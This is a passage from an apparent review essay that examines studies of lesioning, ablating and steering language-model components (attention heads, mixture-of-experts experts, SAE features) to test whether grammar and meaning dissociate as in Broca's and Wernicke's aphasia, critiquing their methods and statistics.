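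Davies gives what is probably the best general reply, which is that nobody should have treated the inference as a proof, because no scientific theory follows deductively from the evidence for it. A double dissociation supports separate modules if they explain the results better than the alternatives do, given everything else we know. Teuber did write of "conclusive proof", but by 1968 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz had pointed out that the conclusion did not follow logically, and he later called the inference "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

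In this form the inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on how plausible modules were beforehand. Davies says cognitive neuropsychology assumes the mind consists of somewhat independent components and uses patients' deficits to identify them. Whether a language model has such components is the point in dispute. But researchers can test rival explanations far more thoroughly in a model than in a patient, because they can repeat an ablation hundreds of times, vary its severity and trace the connections between units.

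Dissociations can also be useful even when they don't establish modules. Chater notes that even a single dissociation is powerful evidence against any theory that cannot reproduce it. A replicated cross-over dissociation between grammar and meaning would rule out the idea that both abilities rely on exactly the same units to exactly the same degree.

### A Donkey Kong transistor

A computer chip allows a direct check on this kind of reasoning because engineers know how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated a 3,510-transistor chip from the era of early home computers. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only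 one game when removed.

A transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* and another needed only for *Space Invaders* would meet the usual standard for a double dissociation. The simulation has no random variation, the lesions are precise and the deficits are total. Jonas and Kording still call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that each transistor is specific to its game. The transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of binary addition, and a game fails if it needs the missing operation. Removing the same transistor might well stop other, untested games.

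The games are a poor guide to function because each one uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Free text from a language model has the same problem, since even one sensible sentence requires agreement, word order, topic and much else. Minimal pairs for one kind of agreement come closer to a single operation. A broad set of such narrow tests would show whether units that seemed to serve agreement were also needed for other tasks.

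### A cross-over with no group of units

An experiment from February 2026 produced a cross-over in a language model without selecting any units. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, worked with the residual stream of Pythia-410M, which holds 1,024 numbers at each token. They changed either the length of this vector or its direction at every token in layers 8 to 15, and kept the other property fixed. To make the comparison fair, they moved the vector by the same distance δ in both cases:

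length: h′ = (1 ± δ/‖h‖) h

direction: ‖h′‖ = ‖h‖, with h′ rotated by θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Suppose a vector has length 20 and δ is 5. The length change makes it 25 or 15, and the direction change turns it by about 14 degrees in a random direction.

Vardhan and Teja measured agreement with 200 minimal pairs from BLiMP and overall prediction with the loss, the average of −log P for the correct next token in ordinary text. The intact model scored 89.5% on agreement and had a loss of 4.11.

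| Change | Agreement accuracy | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Length, δ = 5 | 69.1% | 0.70 |
| Direction, δ = 5 | 87.9% | 3.76 |
| Length, δ = 10 | 56.0% | 3.26 |
| Direction, δ = 10 | 77.1% | 7.06 |

At δ = 5, changing the length lowered accuracy by 20.4 points, while changing the direction lowered it by 1.6. But the direction changes multiplied perplexity by about 43, while the length changes doubled it. Strength alone doesn't explain this pattern, because length changes at δ = 10 and direction changes at δ = 5 raised the loss by similar amounts, yet accuracy was 56.0% after the length changes and 87.9% after the direction changes.

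All 1,024 numbers help determine both the length of the vector and its direction, so there are no separate groups of units here for agreement and general prediction, although these scores alone might suggest them.

Part of the explanation is LayerNorm, a step in which Pythia rescales the input to each layer to a standard size. In later layers, this rescaling partly undoes a change in a vector's length but cannot undo a change in its direction. The two kinds of change were matched at the start, but by the last layer the direction changes had moved the vector by 123.8 and the length changes by 38.9.

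The effect on agreement is harder to explain. Vardhan and Teja found that a word's vector tended to be longer when the word was deeper in the structure of its sentence, and that the length changes mostly removed this relationship. But the original correlation was only 0.14, so depth accounted for about 2% of the variation in length. The effect could also be an artifact of the method, because the experiment chose at random whether to lengthen or shorten a vector. If the two sentences of a minimal pair received different random changes, the model's preference between them would partly reflect those changes rather than the grammar.

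The experiment does not separate grammar from meaning, because predicting the next token requires both. Vardhan and Teja also tested only one grammatical phenomenon, with five random seeds. In TinyLlama, which uses a different rescaling method, small changes in length raised the loss about five times as much as changes in direction, the reverse of the result in Pythia. The cross-over therefore seems to depend on architectural details that have little to do with language.

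### The strongest design

To test selectivity convincingly, researchers would use one dataset to choose a "grammar" set and a "meaning" set of units, and fix both sets before any further testing. They would then ablate each set on new prompts, preferably with different sentence structures as well as different words. They would also ablate matched random sets by the same method, and score every output for both grammar and meaning. Roll and colleagues follow part of this design by comparing two kinds of lesion only within the same model, layer and severity.

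The random sets allow the researchers to subtract the effects of general damage:

S = (grammar loss − random grammar loss) − (meaning loss − random meaning loss)

Suppose ablating the grammar set lowers the grammar score by 30 points and the meaning score by 10, while ablating random sets lowers them by 12 and 8. The grammar set then lowers grammar by 18 points more than the random sets do, and meaning by 2 points more, so S, the difference between the two, is 16. To separate syntax from semantics, the researchers would need a positive S for the grammar set and a negative S for the meaning set. Each set would also have to lower its own score more than the other set does.

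Each ablation should also proceed in steps, for example from 25% of a set to all of it. When Plaut and Shallice removed 20% of the connections to their network's clean-up units, it read 78.9% of concrete words and 78.8% of abstract words, so a study that stopped there would have found no difference. Steps also give a better test of the shared-resource explanation. If grammar and meaning rely on a single resource, any two ablations that lower the grammar score to 80 should leave the meaning score at about the same level. If the meaning score is 89 after one and 50 after the other, a single resource cannot account for both results.

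Plaut and Shallice's network could pass all of these tests, so passing them would show different degrees of reliance but not separate modules. To show separate modules, the researchers would have to ablate the whole grammar set and find no loss of meaning, then ablate the whole meaning set and find no loss of grammar, using tests sensitive enough to detect either loss.

The last step is to restore only some of the ablated units, since restoring all of them would recover the original model. The researchers ablate both the grammar set and the meaning set, then restore one set to the values it had in the intact model on the same text. If the grammar set carries what the model needs for grammar, restoring it should improve grammar much more than meaning. This works best on text written in advance, because when the damaged model writes its own text, the recorded values belong to a different sentence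 as soon as one word changes.

Vardhan and Teja ran a similar test on their two kinds of damage. Restoring the original outputs of the attention layers removed 28.4% of the rise in loss caused by direction changes and 15.2% of the rise caused by length changes. Restoring the original outputs of LayerNorm removed 13.7% and 29.9%, respectively. This supports the idea that the two kinds of damage spread by partly different routes, but each route accounts for less than a third of the harm. In another model, OPT-1.3B, restoring attention helped more after length changes (34.4%) than after direction changes (27.0%).

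## What language models write after components are removed

In five projects from 2025 and 2026, researchers removed or damaged parts of language models and scored the text the models then wrote. No project meets every requirement of the design above. In the first three, researchers reported losses resembling Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia and concluded that grammar and meaning depend on partly different components. In the two most recent, they tested lesions on a wider range of text, and the results are harder to reconcile with that conclusion.

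### Lesions matched to patients' speech

In *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, Wang and Li (2025) damaged the text component of VisualCLA, a Chinese model that can describe pictures. They then had it describe the "Cookie Theft" drawing, a standard clinical picture, and compared its descriptions with those of 51 people with aphasia and 43 without. They scored the similarity to each group's speech by shared words (BLEU-1) and word embeddings (BERTScore).

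The text component has 224 weight matrices, seven in each of its 32 layers. In each matrix, Wang and Li removed the 1% of weights that mattered most when they trained the model on healthy speakers' descriptions. Damage to 16 matrices gave Broca-like text, damage to 5 gave Wernicke-like text, and damage to 3 gave text resembling global aphasia. They conclude that grammatical deficits are the hardest to produce, because they required damage to the most matrices. This conclusion follows only if they had to damage the 16 matrices together. If damage to any one of the 16 had been enough, a larger number would mean the deficit was easier to produce.

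Lesioning whole layers also produced text that most resembled Wernicke's aphasia, but only by a small margin. The average BLEU-1 score was 0.09 for Wernicke's, 0.08 for global and 0.06 for Broca's aphasia, so even the best match shared few words with the patients' speech. *Emergent modularity in large language models*, a longer preprint by Wang, Li and three colleagues, reports a similar pattern, with Wernicke's and conduction aphasia easier to simulate than Broca's and anomic aphasia.

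After the lesions that produced the "global aphasia" result, the model wrote strings such as "t-000}". Matching by resemblance is flawed because a similarity score cannot be used to reject such scrambled model output.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* retests the preprint's method on six English-language models, which told the story of Cinderella and explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Only 15 of 48 lesions produced the intended type of aphasia, according to the method's own similarity scores. The researchers then applied their classifier, which can recognise scramble. Of the 47 answers long enough to score, it labelled 35 as scramble, 8 as normal speech, 4 as conduction or anomic aphasia, and none as Broca's or Wernicke's. One supposedly Broca-like answer to the sandwich question ended "Click Here To Buy Now!" The similarity scores also assigned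 an undamaged model's Cinderella story to Broca's aphasia.

The retest did not include VisualCLA, so some of Wang and Li's original outputs may have been better than these. But resemblance to patients, measured this way, is weak evidence that a model has lost grammar or meaning.

### Experts ranked by their effect on test scores

*Bridging Brains and Models* uses tests of grammar and meaning to choose which parts of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, to ablate. Each of the model's 16 layers has 64 small feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of one large one, and a router picks 8 of them for each token. If experts specialise, they are natural units to ablate.

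The researchers damaged each of the 1,024 experts in turn and measured the effect on two tests. The grammar test used 26 syntactic sets from BLiMP. In the meaning test, the model judged how similar two sentences were, and its score was the correlation between its judgments and human ratings. The researchers then ranked the experts by how much harm damaging each one caused, and damaged them in batches, starting with the top 10%.

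| | Meaning (correlation) | Grammar (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.569 | 75.4% |
| Without the most important expert | 0.447 | 71.8% |
| Without the top 10% | 0.107 | 57.4% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% |
| Experts whose loss alone lowered the score | 551 | 1,020 |

The meaning score lost 81% of its value, and grammar lost 71% of its accuracy above chance. These losses are not very different, but meaning seems to fall much more than grammar if the different floors of the two scales are ignored. The batches also differed in size because each was a percentage of the experts whose removal lowered that score. The top 10% was about 55 experts for meaning and 102 for grammar.

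The same expert in the model's first layer came first in both rankings, and 4 experts were in the top 15 of both, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. The researchers left these 4 out of the batch lesions to make the deficits more specific. That is reasonable for simulating two kinds of aphasia, but it excludes the experts that are most informative about whether grammar and meaning use the same units.

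Specialisation is hard to see lower in the rankings. All but 4 of the 1,024 experts were on the grammar list, so at least 547 of the 551 experts on the meaning list were also on the grammar list. The meaning list may also be mostly noise. If damaging an expert moved the score up or down at random, about 512 experts would lower it, and 551 is not far above that. Damaging the fifteenth-ranked expert lowered the correlation by only 0.005.

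The larger problem is that the researchers report each batch's effect only on its own test. We don't know how the grammar lesion affected meaning or how the meaning lesion affected grammar, so the scores cannot show a dissociation. They also had no random batch of experts for comparison, and they ranked the experts on the same datasets they used to score the lesions.

The method of damage adds another uncertainty. Instead of silencing an expert, the researchers replaced its weights with random numbers between −a and a, where

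a = √(6 / (inputs + outputs))

For a matrix with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a is about 0.045. This keeps the expert's output at a plausible size, by analogy with injured brain tissue that remains active. But the router still sends tokens to the expert, which now adds noise to the residual stream. Some of the damage may come from that noise rather than from the loss of the information stored in the expert.

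The researchers then froze the damaged experts and trained the rest of the model on everyday dialogues. Grammar accuracy rose from 57.4% to 65.4%, recovering 44% of the loss. After a 20% lesion, the meaning score rose from 0.089 to 0.210, recovering 25% of the loss. Training on BLiMP itself raised accuracy on held-out BLiMP items to 98.9%, above the intact model's 75.4%. This gain probably came more from practice with BLiMP's templates than from recovered grammar, and the intact model might have improved as much with the same training.

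### A clinical score for lesions linked to two aphasias

Several of the same researchers added a random control in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, from January 2026. They used OLMoE again, along with OLMo, a related model with ordinary feed-forward layers.

This time they selected units with patients' speech. They trained one copy of each model on 313 samples from people with Broca's aphasia and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's aphasia. During training they scored each weight w as

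importance = Σₛ |gₛ × wₛ|

where gₛ is the gradient at training step s, and added up the scores within each unit. They then lesioned the top 0.5% to 2% of units in the original model. In OLMoE, 2% is about 20 experts.

They scored the damaged models on text versions of four parts of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test: spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. The weighted sum of these scores is an aphasia quotient out of 100, and a person who scores below 93.8 is classified as having aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so a slight loss of any kind would have put them below the cutoff.

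Larger lesions lowered the quotient more, and targeted lesions lowered it more than random lesions of the same size. In OLMo, the Broca-linked and Wernicke-linked lesions led to similar quotients. In OLMoE, the Wernicke-linked lesion lowered the quotient more, and the gap was widest at 2%. The researchers take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models separate the two functions better.

The quotient measures the severity of a deficit, though, not its kind. A model that scores poorly on speech but well on comprehension can have the same quotient as one with the opposite problem, so the similar scores in OLMo don't establish that the deficits were similar. The gap in OLMoE may only mean that one lesion was more severe. Separate results for the four parts of the battery would be much more informative.

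The random control also doesn't rule out that the units that matter when a model learns to imitate Broca's aphasia simply matter for any English text. Losing such units would do more harm than losing random ones. A better control would train a third copy on healthy speakers, rank its units the same way and lesion the top 2%. The Wernicke ranking is also shaky, since one pass through 63 samples in batches of 8 is only about eight training steps.

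The researchers compared the chosen units with their earlier measurements of each unit's importance for BLiMP. In OLMo, the Broca-linked and Wernicke-linked units had very similar profiles. In both models, units linked to either aphasia mattered most for phenomena such as argument structure (which nouns a verb requires) and ellipsis (leaving out words that the context supplies). The Broca-linked units mattered somewhat more for argument structure. These phenomena are mostly structural, which we would not expect if the Wernicke-linked units specialised in meaning.

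The study's only evidence from free text is the answers to "How are you today?" After the Broca-linked lesion, OLMoE's answer was "Yes". A model that can no longer build sentences might answer this way, but so might one that stops too early or didn't understand the question.

### Lesions not chosen for grammar or meaning

Roll and colleagues lesioned every part of each model in turn, so they did not have to choose which units were "syntactic". They studied five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with about 1 billion parameters each. Each layer has seven weight matrices: query, key, value and output in the attention heads, and gate, up and down in the feed-forward layer.

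Each lesion damaged one matrix in one layer at one of four severities, and each damaged model then answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery. The 2,528 lesions produced 112,426 scored outputs, of which 44,527 remained after repeated generations were removed.

Feed-forward and attention lesions did almost equal damage but caused slightly different symptoms. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after feed-forward lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions. Feed-forward lesions more often caused unclear meaning (by 2.2 percentage points), stock phrases (1.7), off-topic answers (1.6), repetition (1.2) and short, simplified utterances (0.9). Attention lesions shifted the text towards phonological and fluency symptoms, such as sound-like errors within words and false starts.

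The difference had the same direction in all three model families and on 18 of the 20 prompts, but it was small. The two symptom profiles were 3.7 points apart on average (95% interval 2.5 to 5.7), and 8.1 points apart when the lesion removed the whole matrix.

The symptoms do not support the idea that feed-forward layers handle meaning and attention heads handle grammar, as some earlier work had suggested. Short, simplified utterances, which count as a syntactic symptom, were more common after feed-forward lesions. Attention lesions did more harm to fluency and phonology, but these are not the same as grammar. After one attention lesion, a model repeated the grammatical sentence "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over.

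Lesion depth did not separate grammar from meaning either. Missing function words, missing word endings and simplified utterances were most common after lesions in the earliest layers, and unclear meaning and wrong words were also concentrated in the first half of the model. Phonological and fluency symptoms peaked about 60% of the way through the model, and lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that models may do the essential processing of structure and meaning in early layers and use later layers to turn the result into text. This is speculative, as they acknowledge, because an early lesion also disturbs the input to every later layer.

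The comparison between models and people used the same scorer on 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a database of transcribed speech. The texts were 1,000 for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

| Symptom | Human texts | Model texts |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Word-finding trouble (anomia) | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
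| Off-topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Greedy decoding without a repetition penalty probably explains part of the high rate of loops, but not why the models' text almost never showed signs of word-finding trouble or empty speech.

Symptoms also combined differently in people and models. In the texts that speech-language pathologists had marked to validate the automatic scoring, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people (a correlation above 0.2), compared with 3 in models. Of the 306 human texts, 50 matched the pattern of a classical syndrome, while none of the 255 model texts did.

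When Roll and colleagues searched for lesions whose effects resembled one type of aphasia more than another, they could still find some. Selecting lesions this way may explain some of the earlier reports.

### A search for heads that produce a chosen aphasia

The October 2026 retest was a side experiment in a much larger study. That study also deliberately looked for resemblance to aphasia, but it used a classifier that could reject scrambled text. The researchers searched for sets of attention heads whose removal would make a model's answer aphasic in general, Broca-like or Wernicke-like. Combining these three targets with 11 models and two prompts (Cinderella and the sandwich) gave 66 settings.

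Their search method, CLAMP, has three steps:

1. Ablate each head alone, and rank the heads by the probability that the classifier gives the target for the resulting answer.
2. Ablate the top head, then the top two, and so on until the probability passes 0.5.
3. Restore heads that the set can do without, and stop when restoring any one of them would bring the probability back to 0.5 or below.

For example, suppose ablating heads A, B and C together gives a Broca probability of 0.60. If the probability is still 0.55 with B restored, B is unnecessary. If restoring either A or C as well would lower the probability below 0.5, the search reports A and C.

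CLAMP reached its target in 54 of the 66 settings: all 22 for aphasia in general, 15 of 22 for Broca's and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. The other 12 ended in scrambled text. CLAMP succeeded in 38 of the 42 settings with older models, while the best method that relied on patients' transcripts instead of the classifier succeeded in 10. The final sets contained between 1 and 578 heads.

A lesion counted as successful if one answer to one prompt passed the classifier. Some of these answers look aphasic. With 101 heads ablated, Llama-2-13B-chat told the Cinderella story as "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." Another successful "Broca" answer was "You have to ask for it!", which is irrelevant to the prompt about making a sandwich but grammatical. For 13 of the 54 lesions, the classifier had already labelled the intact model's answer as scramble, so these cases show no clear loss of normal language.

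The researchers conclude that lesions can isolate "discrete circuits governing distinct language functions". They also call these functions densely entangled, and their results support that claim much better.

The search found both a Broca-like and a Wernicke-like lesion for the same model and prompt in 13 cases. The two lesions shared a median of 54% of the smaller one's heads, which would be about 55 heads for lesions of 101 and 109. Across all 13 cases, the overlap was three times what chance would produce. Heads that made an answer more Broca-like when ablated alone usually made it more Wernicke-like too (a median rank correlation of 0.93).

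The overlap may be somewhat inflated, because ablating one head in a larger model often changes nothing. In Llama-2-13B-chat, 1,305 of the 1,600 heads could each be ablated alone without changing the Cinderella story. These heads tied in the ranking, and the search added tied heads in order from the first layer upwards, whichever aphasia was the target, so two searches that reached the ties would add many of the same heads. A separate overlap figure for Qwen3.5-2B would help, since ablating almost any head in that model changes its answer.

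The most serious evidence against isolated circuits is that the lesions rarely caused the intended aphasia on other prompts. If a set of heads serves grammar, removing it should damage grammar in a story about a first job as well as in one about Cinderella. When the researchers tested the Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions on the narrative they hadn't used in the search and on five prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, the intended aphasia appeared in 1 of 184 scored answers.

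The lesions did harm these other answers, but in a general way. Across all 54 lesions, a language-model judge found a median of 2.7 aphasia symptoms per answer, compared with none for the intact models. The lesioned models got a median of 4 of 15 short comprehension and repetition items right, down from 8.5. They also lost knowledge, which we would not expect from the loss of a grammar circuit. Every Llama-2 lesion cut accuracy on multiple-choice world history questions from around 70% to between 20% and 27%, where guessing gives 25%.

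### What restoring the heads does

The researchers also tested when the ablated heads mattered by restoring all their normal outputs while the model read the prompt, then ablating them again while it wrote. This removed the target aphasia in 53 of 54 cases. Most of the damage therefore occurred while the model read the prompt, probably because the lesion corrupted the information that later tokens take from the prompt.

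For a median of 83% of a lesion's heads, restoring that head alone during the prompt was also enough to remove the target. Of the resulting answers, 80% were scramble and only 13% were normal speech. The lesion had put the model in an unstable state, and changing one head usually moved it to a different kind of failure. The result is therefore not good evidence of a finely tuned circuit in which every part matters.

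Pruning makes the dependence on every head even less surprising. CLAMP removes unnecessary heads from a set until losing any one of the rest would lower the classifier's probability to 0.5 or below, so the final set is only just sufficient. Pruning alone could test around 15,000 versions of a lesion on the same prompt, so chance could easily affect the result.

### Steering compared with lesioning

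The same researchers had more success with steering, which leaves every unit in place. They had each model read patients' transcripts and healthy speakers' transcripts as if they were its own answers, and computed

v = average activation on patients' transcripts − average activation on healthy transcripts

at a given layer. They made one such direction from Broca transcripts and one from Wernicke transcripts, then added a multiple of it to the residual stream at every token. For each model, they tried eight layers and eight strengths on one narrative and kept the weakest setting that reached the target.

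With that setting fixed, seven of the steered models answered six new prompts, and two experts labelled the answers. The table counts an answer under a label if either expert gave it that label.

| Steered towards | Labelled Broca-like | Labelled Wernicke-like |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

These human judgments show a clear cross-over on prompts that the researchers hadn't used to choose the setting. The classifier found the intended type of aphasia in 67 of the 153 steered answers, but in only 1 of 139 answers from the same models with lesions. This counters a possible objection to the lesion results, that the classifier might be unable to recognise either aphasia outside the two narratives it was trained on.

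However, steering is not evidence that the model has lost an ability. An actor can imitate Broca's aphasia without losing any grammar, and the model may be doing something similar. Steering along the direction makes it continue in the style of the transcripts, which it can do with all its knowledge of English intact. The result shows that a model can represent the difference between ungrammatical speech and fluent nonsense, but not which units it needs to write grammatically or to make sense.

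The two directions were also very similar, with a typical cosine of 0.79 to 0.90, where 1 means identical. When the researchers removed the direction common to all aphasic speech, the two remainders pointed in roughly opposite directions, with cosines between −0.65 and −0.41. The arithmetic accounts for part of this opposition, even though it looks like a grammar-meaning axis. The common direction is a weighted average of the directions for the four types of aphasia, so the four remainders have to cancel out, and some must point against others. When the researchers added the Wernicke remainder alone, the models gave Wernicke-like answers in all 22 combinations of model and narrative, which is better evidence that it carries something specific to Wernicke's aphasia.

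Finally, the researchers tried to use these directions to repair the lesions. Removing a lesion's own aphasia direction from every layer eliminated the target aphasia in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of those 53 answers were scramble rather than repaired text. Removing one of three random directions eliminated the aphasia almost as often, in 50 or 51 cases. Adding the lesion's own direction at one layer eliminated it 95% of the time, compared with 91% for a random direction. The repair experiment therefore does not support the idea that the lesion and the direction act on the same function.

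### Where the results agree

These studies reach different conclusions, but in all of them grammar and meaning were hard to damage separately. The most important experts for one were often important for the other, damaging early layers produced both kinds of symptoms, and searches for opposite aphasias kept finding the same heads. The disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give the remaining differences. The most secure of these is the small but repeatable contrast that Roll and colleagues found between attention and feed-forward lesions, which isn't a contrast between grammar and meaning.

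Most of the earlier work also found meaning easier to disrupt than grammar, but in the October study there was almost no difference, with 17 successes for Wernicke's aphasia and 15 for Broca's. Meaning may be easier to disrupt because general damage looks more like Wernicke's aphasia. A model with many small faults can easily write fluent nonsense, whereas a Broca-like answer has to stay on topic while its grammar fails.

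The most recent studies also found that some models tolerate a lot of damage. Roll and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had 81% fewer symptoms than their base versions. In a model with 7 billion parameters, lesions in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Symptoms appeared only when the researchers damaged several layers at once. Removing 25% of the gate weights in those layers caused repetition loops in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for the key matrices. The October study had to ablate between 23 and 276 heads in Llama-2-7B-chat, which is the same size.

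A layer may therefore still have a role in grammar or meaning even if lesioning it causes no symptoms in a large model. Other units may make up for the loss, or the test battery may be too easy to reveal a mild deficit. A larger lesion solves the second problem but also removes more functions. The only clear symptom it produced in the 7-billion-parameter model was looping.

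## Removing grammatical and semantic features

Ablating a set of heads or experts disables a large part of a model. Smaller units, such as SAE features, might let researchers remove grammar or meaning more cleanly. But most experiments on these units measure the probability of a given sentence or next word, or the similarity of internal vectors, without having the model generate text, so they are only indirect evidence about what a damaged model would write. The model wrote answers in only one of the studies below, and these were just a word or two long.

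### Features that respond to errors

A model might use error detectors to avoid ungrammatical text. These are features that activate on a violation and make the sentence less probable. Ablating such a feature should raise the probability of ungrammatical sentences without changing that of grammatical ones. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for error detectors in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They measured sentence probability on BLiMP's minimal pairs, which they grouped into 13 phenomena.

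They gave each SAE feature j a sensitivity score:

Φⱼ = average of (zⱼ on the bad sentence − zⱼ on the good sentence)

where zⱼ is the feature's value at a token, and the average covers all tokens of all pairs. If a feature averages 0.8 on bad sentences and 0.3 on good ones, its score is 0.5. The features with the highest scores (15 per layer in GPT-2) became the candidates.

A feature can score high without detecting errors. BLiMP pairs the unacceptable "The truck has ever tipped over" with "The truck has clearly tipped over", so a feature that responds to the word "ever" could score well. The score is also a plain difference in means, which favours features with large values.

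Hardy and Padó ran each model with the SAE in place and nothing removed, then with the candidates set to zero, and then with an equal number of random features set to zero. The first run is the right baseline because it already includes the SAE's reconstruction error. Let G and B be the log probabilities of the good and bad sentences in that run, and G′ and B′ their values after an ablation. A set of error detectors had to meet three criteria:

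1. Bad sentences become more probable: B′ − B is above zero on average, and higher than with random features.
2. Good sentences stay the same: G′ − G is within 0.05 of zero on average, and not significantly different from its value with random features.
3. Bad sentences are affected more than good ones: B′ − G′ is above zero on average, and higher than with random features.

The table shows how many of the 13 phenomena met each criterion in at least one of the four layers tested, counting only those that also passed the significance test.

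| Model | Bad more probable | Good unchanged | Bad affected more | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 270M | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

All three criteria were met together only once, for one phenomenon in GPT-2. That result is doubtful, because Hardy and Padó don't name the phenomenon and their detailed results for GPT-2 don't include one that leaves good sentences unchanged. This is despite their choosing, for each phenomenon, the layer that satisfied the most criteria.

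In GPT-2, the candidate features for subject-verb agreement have the usual problem of affecting grammatical sentences almost as much as ungrammatical ones. Ablating them raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263 and of grammatical ones by 0.229, which is 87% as much. If these are natural logs, the ungrammatical sentences became about 30% more probable and the grammatical ones about 26%. Random ablation made both about 2% less probable, so the candidates clearly do affect ungrammatical sentences. But they may respond to anything unexpected, and errors may just be slightly more unexpected than other text. Hardy and Padó similarly suggest that such features often encode general fluency.

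### A flaw in the third criterion

The formula for the third criterion compares the probabilities of good and bad sentences after the ablation, but it should compare how much each probability changed. For agreement, the candidates fail only because good sentences were still more probable after the ablation (B′ − G′ = −0.121). Before the ablation, the difference was about −0.155, so the ablation raised the probability of bad sentences more than that of good ones, by 0.263 − 0.229 = 0.034, compared with 0.001 for random features. This effect is small but in the right direction.

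An ablation can also satisfy the formula while doing the opposite of what the criterion requires. In the detailed GPT-2 results, B′ − G′ is positive for eight phenomena, but for seven of them the bad sentences were already more probable before the ablation. One of the seven is island effects, the rules that forbid questions like "What did she meet the man who bought?" For these, the ablation lowered the scores of bad sentences more than those of good ones (0.796 versus 0.735). The ablation turned a preference for good sentences into a preference for bad ones only for filler-gap dependencies, which link a question word to the place it would normally occupy.

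Measured by change from the baseline, the ablation favoured bad sentences over good ones in 12 of the 13 phenomena, each time by more than random ablation did. We can't tell from the averages alone how many of these differences are significant, but the candidates probably carry some information about violations, which the published counts understate.

The requirement that good sentences stay the same has a milder problem. For irregular verb forms, the targeted ablation changed good sentences by 0.016 and the random one by 0.029. This counts as a failure because the two differ significantly, even though the targeted ablation changed them less. With enough sentence pairs, almost any difference becomes significant, so a better requirement would be that the change stay below a fixed limit. But this would reverse the failure for at most three of the 13 phenomena. In the other ten, good sentences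 changed by more than 0.05, and they were still mostly affected when Hardy and Padó removed only the top feature.

The conclusion that these features are not clean error detectors therefore still holds, but it doesn't show that the models have no such detectors. The score may have missed them, the SAEs may have absorbed them into other features, or the information may be spread over several layers, as Hardy and Padó acknowledge.

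### Different units for different rules

Hardy and Padó also found no features that served all 13 phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing the top 1% of units for each of BLiMP's 67 narrower phenomena across all 2,211 pairs.

The overlaps ranged from 86% to 0.05%, where chance would give 1%. The highest was between two versions of determiner-noun agreement, one that changes the noun and one that changes the determiner. Within categories, the average overlap was 69% for determiner-noun agreement, 40% for subject-verb agreement and 23% for words like "herself" and what they refer to. The sets for phenomena involving quantifiers barely overlapped with one another, though repeating the search on new sentences found much the same units for each phenomenon. No unit in any model was in all 67 sets.

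A set of "syntax units" chosen by testing one grammatical phenomenon will miss most of the units for others. Removing that set could leave much of a model's grammar intact, so the model's score on a broad grammar test might hardly fall.

Ablating the selected units harmed performance more than ablating random ones, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested each set only on the phenomenon they had used to select it. They again measured which of the given sentences the model preferred. We don't know whether removing the subject-verb units also harms the model's handling of "herself", as the overlap suggests it should, or whether it harms the model's handling of meaning. Testing every set on all 67 phenomena and on a measure of meaning would show whether the model uses the shared units for more than one phenomenon.

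When the researchers searched the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers separately, they found that the units selected for agreement were mostly in feed-forward layers, while those selected for filler-gap dependencies and the rules for words such as "ever" were mostly in attention layers. The researchers suggest that feed-forward layers handle more local relations and attention handles more distant ones. If so, lesions of the two components could produce different symptoms because they damage different parts of grammar, even if neither component specialises in meaning.

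Agreement units also overlapped between languages, by 10% on average for Russian and English and 2.2% for Chinese and English. Kryvosheieva and colleagues attribute such differences to how similar the languages' syntax is, and across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units. Chinese may also differ because some of its "agreement" depends on meaning. A Chinese number or determiner needs a classifier before the noun, and the right classifier depends on traits of what the noun refers to, such as its shape and whether it is alive.

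### One plural feature with opposite effects

Agreement looks simpler when researchers follow a single property, as Solinsky and Pakhomov did with grammatical number. They measured the model's tendency to predict singular or plural forms as the next word, combining the results over 367 pairs of verbs.

The three models studied mostly had features for the plural and treated the singular as the default. In Gemma-2-2b, setting the main plural feature to the value it has with a singular subject moved the verb preference 56% of the way to the singular in sentences such as "The men that the dog sees". The reverse change, in sentences with singular subjects, moved it only 26% of the way to the plural. In Llama-3.1-8b, the reverse change had the larger effect (69% against 46%), so which change has more effect depends on the model. But if a model marks the plural, ablating its plural features will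 mainly harm sentences with plural subjects, and a test with too many singular subjects would miss the deficit.

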